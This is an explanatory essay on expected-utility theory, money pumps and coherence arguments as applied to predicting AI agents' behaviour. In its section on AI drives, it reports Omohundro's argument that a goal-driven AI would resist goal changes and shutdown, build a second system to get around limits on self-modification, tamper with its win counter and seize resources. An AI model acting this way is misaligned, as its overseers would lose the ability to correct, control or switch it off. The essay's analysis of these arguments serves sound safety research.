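# What microeconomic theory teaches about AI agents: expected utility, preferences and incentives

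## Preferences, lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Microeconomics studies how individual people, households and firms make choices, and how those choices interact. Its core theory explains what it means to have preferences, when a chooser's behaviour amounts to maximising something, and how one party can get useful work out of another whose aims and abilities are hidden. Little of this depends on the chooser being human, so AI safety researchers use the same theory to predict how capable AI agents will behave, to design agents that accept shutdown, and to set incentives for systems whose aims are unknown.

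Many of those uses go back to a single result about agents, which here means anything that chooses among options, whether a person, a firm or a program. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picked the option with the highest utility on average. Much of the disagreement over what economics can teach about AI is about whether capable agents will meet those conditions and how much follows if they do.

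### Preferences, and why a ranking is not enough

A preference is a comparison between two options. Economists start from the relation "at least as good as", written ≿, and use it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p ≿ q holds and q ≿ p does not. It is indifferent between them, written p ∼ q, when both hold.

An AI assistant asked to write a report can deliver a full report, a short one or none, and it prefers them in that order. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent this ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that such numbers exist for any finite set of options exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive (the first two of the four axioms below). Economists call these numbers ordinal utilities because only their order matters, so 100, 2 and 1 would represent the same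 ranking.

A ranking alone may not determine the best choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the assistant can either write the short report or attempt the full one, with a 50% chance of running out of time and producing nothing. If the full report, the short report and nothing are worth 3, 2 and 1, the attempt is worth 2 on average, the same as the short report. If they are worth 100, 2 and 1, the ranking is unchanged, but the attempt is worth 50.5 on average and is clearly the better choice.

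Von Neumann and Morgenstern's remedy, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926, was to ask about the agent's preferences between gambles as well. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The probabilities add up to 1, and a certain outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. If the outcomes are a full report, a short report and no report, in that order, the risky attempt is the lottery (0.5, 0, 0.5) and a guaranteed short report is (0, 1, 0). Two lotteries p and r can be combined into a third, αp + (1 − α)r, which yields p with probability α and r otherwise. A fair coin flip between the risky attempt and the guaranteed short report is therefore the lottery (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

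That last calculation relies on a further assumption that the agent cares only about the final chances, not about how many stages the gamble has. Someone who enjoys the suspense of winning a ticket to a second raffle violates this assumption.

### The four axioms

The first axiom, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent). An investor comparing two similar portfolios will usually satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia challenges it with a choice between making two more people literate and having two more people live to sixty. A thoughtful person might have no view about which is better and yet not regard them as equally good. Many philosophers think such a person makes no mistake, because rationality governs the judgements people have but doesn't require them to have a judgement about everything. Most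 decision theorists require only that the missing comparisons could be filled in without violating the other axioms.

Transitivity requires that if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r, which rules out circular preferences. A traveller who ranks flights only by price will never violate this, but a car buyer might if speed stands out when she compares the first car with the second, safety when she compares the second with the third, and beauty when she compares the third with the first. Each comparison makes sense by itself, but together they can form a loop. Some philosophers accept such loops. Others, including John Broome, reply that a fully described car cannot become better or worse depending on what it is compared with. Another argument for transitivity is practical, since an agent with circular preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it with less than it started with (a money pump).

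Continuity concerns extreme outcomes. If p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

Under the continuity axiom, an agent that ranks three options prefers a gamble between the best and the worst to the middle option if the chance of the worst is small enough, and prefers the middle option to the gamble if the chance of the best is small enough. Many people say they would not accept any probability of death, however small, in return for $10, and an agent that truly chose this way would violate the axiom. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note despite the small risk of being killed, so their behavior satisfies the axiom even though their stated principle is inconsistent with it.

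The fourth axiom, independence, is the one that gives expected utility its shape. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any α above 0 and up to 1,

p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r.

If two gambles share a component, that component should not affect which gamble is better. Suppose a vending machine takes the coin and dispenses nothing one time in ten. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should still choose tea, because the chance of getting nothing is the same either way.

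The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation in 1953. In one version, a ticket is drawn at random from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A because B is a sure thing and A carries a small risk of paying nothing. Many of them also prefer C to D, because both are risky and C has the larger prize. But A and B pay the same on tickets 35–100, and so do C and D. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Independence therefore implies that anyone who prefers B to A also prefers D to C. Some people do not want to change their minds even after this is explained to them, which is why the example still troubles decision theorists who regard independence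 as a requirement of reason.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem can now be put exactly. Let there be a finite set of outcomes, and let an agent have preferences over all the lotteries on them. The preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome x a number u(x), such that

p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

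Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Results of this form are called representation theorems. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), they generally state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective rationalises it.

Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* shows in three parts that the axioms yield a utility function, that this function is unique in a sense explained below, and that any agent with such a function satisfies the axioms. Most of the ideas are in the first part, which Li (2025) presents as a construction in *From Axioms to Algorithms*.

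There are finitely many outcomes and the agent can rank them, so there is a best outcome, b, and a worst, w. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent among everything, and every utility can be 0. Otherwise, when two gambles have only b and w as prizes, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of b. The other gamble moves some probability from b to w, and by independence, replacing b with w in part of a gamble makes the whole gamble worse.

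Any other outcome x can be compared with a gamble that gives b with probability α and w otherwise. When α is 0, the gamble is w, which is no better than x. When α is 1, it is b, which is no worse. By continuity, a gamble strictly better than x remains better if α falls very slightly, and a gamble strictly worse remains worse if α rises very slightly. The preference therefore can't jump from one to the other as α increases. At some value of α neither option is better, and by completeness the agent is indifferent there. Only one such value exists, because the agent would strictly prefer any higher chance of b. This probability is defined as the utility of x. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

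The last step extends the numbers from single outcomes to lotteries. In any lottery, we can replace each outcome x with the gamble on b and w that the agent considers equally good. By independence, the agent considers the resulting lottery as good as the original. Its only prizes are b and w, and the overall chance of b is Σ p(x)u(x), the original lottery's expected utility. Of any two lotteries, the agent therefore prefers the one whose equivalent gamble gives b the higher chance, which is the one with the higher expected utility.

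The converse is quicker. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Any two numbers stand in some order and never form a circle, which gives completeness and transitivity. Averages move smoothly as the probabilities change, which gives continuity. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one adds the same amount to both averages and shrinks the gap between them without reversing it, which gives independence. Allais's gambles show the same thing from the other side. Preferring B to A would require

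0.34 u($2,400) > 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500),

after the part common to both has dropped out, and preferring C to D would require the opposite inequality. No assignment of utilities can deliver both.

Mathematicians have also checked the theorem with proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a derivation. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, verified that the axioms are necessary and sufficient, and Li did something similar in the proof language Lean. A proof assistant guarantees that the derivation is valid, but it does not check whether the axioms are the right ones. Li's continuity axiom, for instance, applies even when p and q are tied. If p and q are the same lottery, the axiom requires some mixture of p with something worse to be better than p, which independence rules out. Only an agent indifferent among all lotteries could therefore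 satisfy all of Li's axioms. The continuity axiom given above avoids this problem by requiring strict preference on both sides.

### A worked example

Suppose the assistant is indifferent between a guaranteed short report and a gamble with an 80% chance of the full report and a 20% chance of none. If we set its utility at 1 for the full report and 0 for none, its utility for the short report is 0.8. It therefore prefers the short report to a fair coin flip between the full report and none, which has an expected utility of 0.5. But it would prefer a gamble with a 90% chance of the full report and a 10% chance of none, which has an expected utility of 0.9, to the short report.

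The same numbers can be used to rank options nobody has asked about. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of producing the full report, a 30% chance of the short one and a 10% chance of none. The short report is as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the full report and a 20% chance of none, so its 30% splits into 24% for full and 6% for none. The plan is therefore as good as an 84% chance of the full report, which is slightly better than a guaranteed short one.

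If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 3, the full report scores 13, the short one 11 and no report 3. The coin flip then has an expected utility of 8, still below the short report, and the mixed plan has 11.4, still just above it. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, replacing u with 10u + 3 turns each expected utility E into 10E + 3, which keeps all lotteries in the same order. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would do the same, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves their order.

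Only changes of scale and origin preserve the agent's preferences over gambles. Squaring the original utilities, for example, gives 1, 0.64 and 0. The three outcomes stay in the same order, but the 80% gamble now has an expected utility of 0.8 and the short report only 0.64, so the agent is no longer indifferent between them. Utility is unique up to scale and origin in the sense that, once the best and worst outcomes have their numbers, the short report's number must be four-fifths of the way from the worst to the best.

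Because of that freedom, a utility of zero has no special meaning. The assistant's 0 for "none" marks the bottom of a scale and does not make that outcome neutral or worthless. The freedom also means that the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. Two people might rank the same three holidays alike and be indifferent at the same odds, even though the best holiday is a dream come true for one and, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's phrase, "the best of a bad lot" for the other. Adding their utilities would require a further assumption about how the two scales line up.

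### What the theorem does not show

The theorem concerns what an agent chooses and does not show how the agent makes those choices. An assistant could satisfy all four axioms by following a habit or a table of stored answers, with nothing inside it that corresponds to the number 0.8. The article *Decision Theory* on Encyclopedia.com treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself; rational agents "merely act as if" they maximise it. We assign the short report a utility of 0.8 because of what the assistant would choose, so the number does not explain why it chooses the report over the coin flip. Some agents may well compute utilities, but we would need evidence beyond their choices to know that.

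An agent can satisfy the theorem's axioms without being selfish, because the outcomes can include anything, such as how strangers fare. A person who cares only about famine relief can satisfy them. An agent can also be averse to risk in money. If someone's utility for money is its square root, a coin flip between $100 and nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as $25 for certain. To maximise expected utility, that person would give up the coin flip for any sure amount over $25, even though the flip pays $50 on average.

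The axioms restrict only how an agent's choices fit together, so satisfying them does not make its goals good. If the assistant's preferences were reversed, so that it most preferred to deliver nothing, it would still satisfy the axioms. Andrews, who proposes using axioms of this sort to evaluate and train AI models, warns that a model could pass every test while the beliefs and utilities behind its choices were "terrible".

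The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility as a theory of how people should decide from its frequent use in classical economics as a theory of how they do decide. People's choices in Allais's gambles count directly against the descriptive theory, but they count against the normative theory only if those choices are reasonable.

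### Beliefs, observed choices and delegated tasks

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, as in a casino, but in most decisions the agent has to judge the probabilities herself, as a mountaineer judges the weather before trying for a summit. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, yields a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a comfortable one if it does not. From six axioms on preferences between acts, Savage derived a utility function and a unique set of probabilities for the states, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The probabilities are inferred from preferences between bets. If you would rather bet on rain than on a fair coin landing heads twice in a row, but would rather bet on a single toss landing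 heads than on rain, all for the same prize, you treat the probability of rain as between a quarter and a half. Comparisons with longer runs of tosses narrow the range. This method requires that the value of a prize not depend on the state in which you receive it, and that the event you prefer to bet on not depend on the size of the prize.

Savage's result requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones, such as an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Richard Jeffrey's later theory does not require these acts, but in general it does not determine a single set of probabilities.

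If choices can disclose both beliefs and desires, one might define preferences without referring to mental states at all. The revealed preference view, long popular among economists, does this by equating an agent's preferences with whatever its choices show. On this view completeness is almost automatic, since an agent that has to choose will always choose something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, so an agent can pick one option without thinking it better.

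A person's choices can still contradict the theory of revealed preference. Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and a shopper with $4 buys two coffees. She could have bought two teas and had money left over, so she has revealed a preference for the two coffees. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends her $4 on two teas, when two coffees would have cost $2. She has now revealed the opposite preference, and no single utility function on which more is better can account for both weeks. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits the maximisation of some such function exactly when it contains no conflict of this kind, either direct or through a chain of comparisons. Andrews notes that a finite test suits work on AI models because some classical axioms, such as continuity, have no implications for a finite list of options.

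The remaining two terms describe a relationship between two parties. A principal delegates a task, and an agent, in this narrower sense, carries it out. Shop owners delegate to sales staff, patients to doctors, and users to AI assistants. Their aims may differ, and the principal usually cannot see everything the agent knows or does. An owner who pays a salesman purely by commission may find that he talks customers into goods they later return. The fault lies in her rule, since he is acting on his own preferences under it. Economists usually model both sides as maximisers of expected utility and ask which rule would serve the principal best, given that the agent will respond to it in its own interest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists "agent" among the terms that economics shares with reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward, but uses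 differently. In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever learns to act in an environment, and the word does not necessarily imply that anyone has hired it or that its aims are its own.

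## The case that capable AI agents will come to maximise expected utility

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem describes agents whose preferences meet the four axioms, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI system's preferences will meet them. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) granted that it is hard to argue that a system which developed in some complicated way must obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it much easier to show that a system which breaks them is worse off for it.

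According to the coherence argument, capable agents will maximise expected utility because any other agent is liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent that is good at getting what it wants should notice when it is following such strategies and stop. If only expected utility maximisers avoid them, capable agents will end up behaving like expected utility maximisers.

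Omohundro called the habits "vulnerabilities". Almost anything a system might try to do takes space, time, matter and usable energy, and a vulnerability uses these up without any benefit by the system's own standards. One of his examples is a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and returned every day for a month to do the same.

If shiny bumpers had been common while the species evolved, natural selection would have removed birds like this one. But selection corrects only the mistakes that come up, and market competition corrects only those that rivals already exploit. A self-improving AI, which understands its own workings and can change them, could search for weaknesses that nothing has yet exposed and remove them wherever the repair takes few enough resources. Omohundro therefore expected systems of every design, from neural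 networks to theorem provers, to converge on the rational agent described in economics textbooks. He thought that model would fit AI systems much better than it fits people.

### A cent for every trade

The standard illustration of a dominated strategy is the money pump against circular preferences. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She has a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar. A trader offers to swap her slice for pineapple for one cent, then the pineapple for onion for another cent, then the onion for mushroom for a third.

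If each preference is worth more than a cent to her, she accepts all three offers and ends up with the slice she started with and 97 cents. After 33 rounds she has one cent left, and she could have kept the dollar by refusing every offer. She loses even if nobody collects the money, since, as Yudkowsky notes, the cent can stand for the time she wastes moving slices around.

This customer treats every offer as if it were the last. If she knew about all three in advance, she would realise that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with mushroom and three cents poorer. She would rather have pineapple and be one cent poorer, so she would stop after the first offer, and nobody would have exploited her. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, but he gives another pump that works on people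 with foresight.

In his version, the trader begins by offering to go away for one cent. If the customer refuses, he will offer her onion for her mushroom slice, free of charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer her pineapple for it, also free. She reasons backwards from the end:

1. At the last offer she would take the pineapple, because she prefers it to mushroom.
2. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between onion now and pineapple later, and she would take the onion.
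3. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between mushroom at a cost of one cent and onion. She prefers the mushroom, so she pays.

She has paid for a slice she could have kept for free by refusing every offer. She knew she could refuse them all, but she also knew that, given her preferences, she would not.

The game ends as soon as she pays, so the argument avoids a weakness of other money pumps aimed at agents who plan ahead: it does not depend on how she would reason after making a mistake. Gustafsson also shows that a trader can string many such rounds together, so that a customer who reasons this way pays more than $1,000,000 at the outset to keep what she already has.

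### Paying before and after a draw

A similar scheme works against agents that violate independence. In another version of Allais's gambles, an agent prefers $1 million for sure to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Each option in the second choice gives an 11% chance of the matching option in the first, and otherwise nothing (11% of 10/11 is 10%). By independence, the agent's preference should not reverse.

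Yudkowsky, using slightly different odds, shows how the agent can lose money. In his example there are 100 tickets, of which 89 are blank and 11 are live. If a live ticket comes up, a switch determines the prize. At setting A the agent gets $1 million, and at setting B it gets a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

The switch starts at A, so before the draw the agent has an 11% chance of $1 million. It would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million, so it pays a cent to move the switch to B. Then someone draws a ticket. If the ticket is live, A now gives $1 million for certain, while B gives a gamble that might leave the agent with nothing. The agent prefers the certainty, so it pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

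| Ticket | Leaves the switch alone | Pays to move it both times |
|---|---|---|
| Blank (89%) | $0 | −$0.01 |
| Live (11%) | $1,000,000 | $999,999.98 |

The agent that pays is worse off whichever ticket comes up. To avoid this, it has to decide whether the extra $4 million is worth more than a tenth of what the first million is worth. If so, it should choose the gamble on $5 million in both cases, and if not, the $1 million in both.

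Some people would answer that they value the feeling of certainty itself. Yudkowsky agrees that such feelings are real and worth something, though they don't fit the formal theory. But he doubts that a minute of relief is a good reason to pass up a likely $5 million.

Foresight helps here too, because an agent that knows it will move the switch back has no reason to pay to move it. Gustafsson's version therefore starts the switch at B, and the trader offers to go away for a cent. If the agent refuses and a live ticket comes up, he will offer to move the switch to A for free. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing the first offer amounts to taking an 11% chance of $1 million. It prefers the 10% chance of $5 million, even after paying a cent, so it pays for a gamble it could have kept for free by refusing both offers.

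### Does anyone need to run the pump?

All these schemes need a trader who knows the agent's preferences and makes the right offers in the right order. Gustafsson's argument requires only that such a trader be possible, because he is asking what rationality requires, and he thinks a person's rationality cannot depend on whom she happens to meet. He says he is not trying to show that orderly preferences are useful.

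An AI system with circular preferences may lose nothing if it never meets a trader who exploits them, and then neither its developers nor the system itself would have much reason to remove them. To support a prediction about AI, defenders of the coherence argument must therefore show either that ordinary circumstances impose similar losses or that capable systems will repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Omohundro argued for the second, and the theorems discussed below are attempts to show the first.

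The money pumps that work even on agents with foresight also assume that an agent makes each choice by considering only what it can still get, ignoring any earlier plan and anything it has already passed up. The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this assumption. Under McClennen's alternative, resolute choice, an agent chooses the best plan at the start and then carries it out, even when it would choose differently without the plan.

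A resolute pizza customer plans to refuse every offer and does so, keeping her slice and her dollar. In the ticket game, a resolute agent whose switch starts at B leaves it there when a live ticket comes up. It gets the 10% chance of $5 million that it wanted and pays nothing. If offered a choice between $1 million and the 10/11 gamble with no draw beforehand, it would still take the $1 million. So it violates independence without losing anything.

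Gustafsson replies by asking how an agent could keep to a plan it would rather abandon. He considers it irrational for the agent to simply act against its preferences, because they already include everything it cares about. If making the plan changes its preferences, the agent escapes the money pump only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. If making the plan leaves it unable to do anything else, then it had the extra option of binding itself at the start, and a trader can find a case where doing so is not worthwhile.

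The agent might instead care about keeping its plans for their own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is a mistake as well. By the time the customer is choosing between mushroom and pineapple, the reasons for her plan no longer apply, and having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

These replies are better suited to showing what is rational than to predicting what engineers will build. Gustafsson denies that making a plan removes a person's ability to deviate from it, partly because planning does not feel that way. Engineers can write a program that carries out whatever plan it has adopted, and the program does not have to pay for that ability at the first offer. If capable AI systems work like this, they could avoid dominated strategies without satisfying independence.

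### The complete class theorem

In *Complete Class* (2018), Abram Demski objects more generally that money-pump arguments use losses in imaginary games to justify restrictions on real decisions. He prefers a result by the statistician Abraham Wald because it identifies a better option in the decision the agent actually faces.

Suppose an agent does not know which of two worlds it is in, and has three actions with these utilities:

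| Action | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 |
| Left | 1 | 10 |
| Right | 10 | 1 |

Neither Left nor Right is better than Safe in both worlds, but flipping a fair coin to choose between them is. The coin flip has an expected utility of 5.5 in each world. No beliefs about how likely the two worlds are could justify Safe either. If World 1 is at least as likely as World 2, Right has an expected utility of at least 5.5, and otherwise Left has an expected utility of more than 5.5.

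The complete class theorem generalises the example. A decision rule is admissible if no available alternative does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. When there are finitely many worlds and actions, every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds. Conversely, a rule that maximises expected utility is admissible if every world has a positive probability, because an alternative that did better in one world and no worse in the others would have higher expected utility.

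The proof is geometric. Each rule is a point on a graph, with its utility in World 1 on one axis and its utility in World 2 on the other. Since the agent can randomise between any two rules, the available points form a solid shape with no dents. If a rule is admissible, the shape contains no point that improves on it, so a straight line through the rule's point separates the shape from all the improvements. The slope of that line gives the probabilities, even if the agent has never thought about them. In the example, the line runs through Left and Right, and its slope gives each world a probability of one half.

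Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a version of this result for statistical procedures. Under weak conditions, for every procedure there is one that is optimal for some assignment of probabilities and has no higher risk, whatever the truth turns out to be.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that critics who attack the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are criticising the wrong theorem. That theorem starts with known probabilities and preferences between lotteries, so it cannot show why an agent would have either. Theorems like Wald's and Savage's derive the probabilities. Wentworth reads them as showing that a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser, under some probabilities, or wastes resources. On this approach, an observer can infer that a system prefers X to Y if it gives up energy or money to get from Y to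 X.

The complete class theorem shows somewhat less than this, because it takes the utilities in the table as given. Averaging 1 and 10 to get 5.5 makes sense only if the agent already evaluates gambles within each world by expected utility, and Demski first applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem inside each world to ensure that it does. He then sketches a way to do without the independence axiom. If we count each way a coin could land as a separate world, any rule that violates independence can be improved in some world without doing worse in any other, so it isn't admissible.

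Wentworth also thinks the known theorems are incomplete. An idealised financial market wastes nothing, yet in general it does not behave like a single expected utility maximiser. He expects the right theorem to differ from all the present ones. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further and denies that any of the usually cited theorems supports the coherence argument's central claim.

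### A theorem about a robot and three rooms

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves a small result that involves neither money nor traders. An agent makes a series of moves, each with only one possible result, and all that matters is where it ends up. Suppose a robot can go to any of three rooms every minute, its success depends only on which room it is in after an hour, and it always stays where it is.

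The robot chooses the kitchen over the hall when it starts in the kitchen, but the hall over the kitchen when it starts in the hall. Both choices can be optimal only if the two rooms are equally valuable. The same reasoning applies to the third room, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if it makes no difference where it ends up.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this by working backwards from the final states, valuing each earlier position as highly as the best final state the agent can reach from it. Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) introduces this kind of consistency with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, where each result must equal the sum of the two before it. If an agent sometimes picks one final state over another and sometimes does the reverse, its behaviour can be optimal only if it values the two equally. When reversals like this connect all the final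 states, the behaviour is optimal only if the agent values them all equally. Any other behaviour is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal. If an agent is only nearly optimal, a reversal shows that the two values are close.

The result requires that only the final state has value. If the robot could also earn rewards along the way, an observer could make any behaviour optimal by supposing that the robot is rewarded for whatever it does. This is the basis of a common objection that every system maximises some utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a real constraint on agents that mainly try to bring about distant outcomes. A system that cares only about immediate results can fail their test without making a mistake.

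They call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. If the robot could not tell which room it was in, the proof would fail. The theorem therefore supports only a consistent ranking of outcomes, which is much weaker than expected utility maximisation.

### How strong the pressure might be

Riley Harris's *Summary*, which outlines a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, lists three claims that would let us predict an AI system's behaviour from the coherence argument: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximisers do. The first claim is a forecast about what capable systems will be like. Money pumps and coherence theorems are relevant to the second.

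No real system could be perfectly coherent, because checking every choice against every other would take too much computation. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks it matters little for the forecast. If a system is much more capable than people, its remaining mistakes may be too subtle for us to notice, and it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues more modestly that coherence arguments describe a pressure towards consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely, which can exist even if no system ever becomes perfectly coherent.

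In a 2025 debate about corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, expected utility theory was defended by comparing it to Newton's theory of gravity. The argument was that gaps in Newton's theory are no reason to ignore its predictions, and that expected utility is likewise the best theory of rational agents we have. Critics answered that Newton's theory is accurate in almost every everyday setting, and that physicists know where it breaks down. They said that people, animals and language models regularly depart from expected utility, and that nobody has a reliable rule for when the theory applies. One critic added that it ignores the physical resources every real agent needs for computation.

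The critics are right that the theory's record is nowhere near as good as Newton's, and Omohundro already thought the theory described people badly. But the forecast is about systems more capable than any in the critics' examples, so those examples count less against the forecast than against the theory. For the same reason, the forecast has little direct evidence to support it and rests mostly on theory.

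### What would follow for AI

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. He argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that even this robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful.

Suppose the designers of a chess-playing robot want to change its goal so that it also values playing checkers. The robot judges the change by its current goal. With the new goal it would spend some of its time on checkers and win fewer games of chess, so it has a reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to almost any change to almost any goal, so Omohundro expects advanced systems to keep their goals stable.

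He allows for three exceptions. A system's goal might refer to the stored goal itself, so that changing the stored goal is the best way to satisfy it. A complicated goal might take up so much memory that the system does better to delete the parts it never expects to use. Or a system might give itself a desire for revenge and let others see it to deter them from attacking.

A separate worry is that the robot might cheat. If its goal is to increase the number in an internal register that counts its wins, it can change the number without playing chess. But a robot whose goal is to win actual games does not get closer to it by changing the number, and has a reason to protect the register from tampering.

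The same logic gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. Reducing the chance of shutdown by one percentage point then raises its expected wins by 100. Preventing the robot from modifying itself may not help, because a capable system would look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building a second system to do what it is prevented from doing.

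More computers, energy and materials would also help a chess machine win more games. Given a long enough horizon, Omohundro says, it would want to build a spaceship, because most resources are in space. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) groups these tendencies into four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro largely welcomes creativity, since the search for new ways to meet a goal could lead to art and invention as well as better engineering.

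Omohundro's *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The qualification is needed because none of the four drives follows from the axioms alone. A robot whose strongest preference was to be switched off could satisfy every axiom and would have no reason to resist shutdown. The prediction also requires that AI systems have goals that staying on and gaining resources would help them achieve, which Omohundro thinks is true of almost all goals. He considers giving systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, but expects the pressure to acquire more to remain.

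## The case that expected utility says little about how an AI will behave

Omohundro's chess robot could have almost any goal other than winning at chess and still satisfy the axioms. Some AI safety researchers therefore think we would learn very little from the coherence argument even if it succeeded, because a system that maximises expected utility could do anything at all.

### The twitching robot

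Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known version of this objection in 2018. Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. It makes no plans and gathers no resources, and it is hard to name anything it is trying to achieve. Shah's construction shows that it maximises expected utility all the same:

1. Write down the robot's policy, a rule that gives the action it takes after each possible history of the world so far.
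2. Give an action a utility of 1 if the policy prescribes it after that history, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up the utilities over time. The robot scores 1 at every step, and a robot that did anything else would score less.

The same steps work for a program that always picks the option labelled "A", and for any other behaviour.

The construction needs a small fix if the robot can be shut down. Suppose its policy is to twitch for nine minutes and then lie still while someone unplugs it. It earns one point for each minute it follows the policy, so it scores 10. If it rolled out of reach in the tenth minute, it would lose that point but could then follow its policy for another 50 minutes and score 59. To make the original behaviour optimal again, we give the robot no points after it first departs from the policy.

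Shah still finds content in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which he reads as a result about how briefly an agent's choices can be described. Among 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, so a full record of an agent's choices between them has 4,950 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes holds the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries on those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, 100 numbers are enough to work out its choice between any two lotteries. However, the numbers can be anything, and the danger from an AI system depends mostly on which outcomes get the high ones.

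He also considers a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous there too. But continuity and independence are about gambles, so in such a world the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking, and that alone seems unlikely to make a machine a threat.

Shah argues that the twitching robot need not be stupid, because a system could contain an excellent model of the world and never act on it. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from any theorem. Shah does expect people to build AI systems with goals, and he takes the risk seriously. He thinks the case for worry has to rest on evidence about what people will build and how they will train it.

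*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests a way to separate the robot from systems that pursue something. We could predict the robot with a very short program that prints "it twitches again" over and over. We could also use a program that models the universe, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one with the highest utility, but it would be far longer and no more accurate. For a strong chess engine, the description based on a goal, "it plays whatever wins", is much shorter than a list of its moves. This is a sensible test of whether a utility function is worth attributing to something, but it gives no reason to expect that a capable AI will pass.

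### The traveller who goes in a circle

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that even money pumps show any behaviour to be plainly incoherent. He points out that the axioms concern preferences at a single moment between mutually exclusive outcomes. The coherence argument applies them to what an agent does over time, so anyone making it has to define the outcomes.

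His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, her choices are coherent because she preferred a history that includes a round trip, as tourists do. On this definition, no series of choices can be incoherent, which is also Shah's result.

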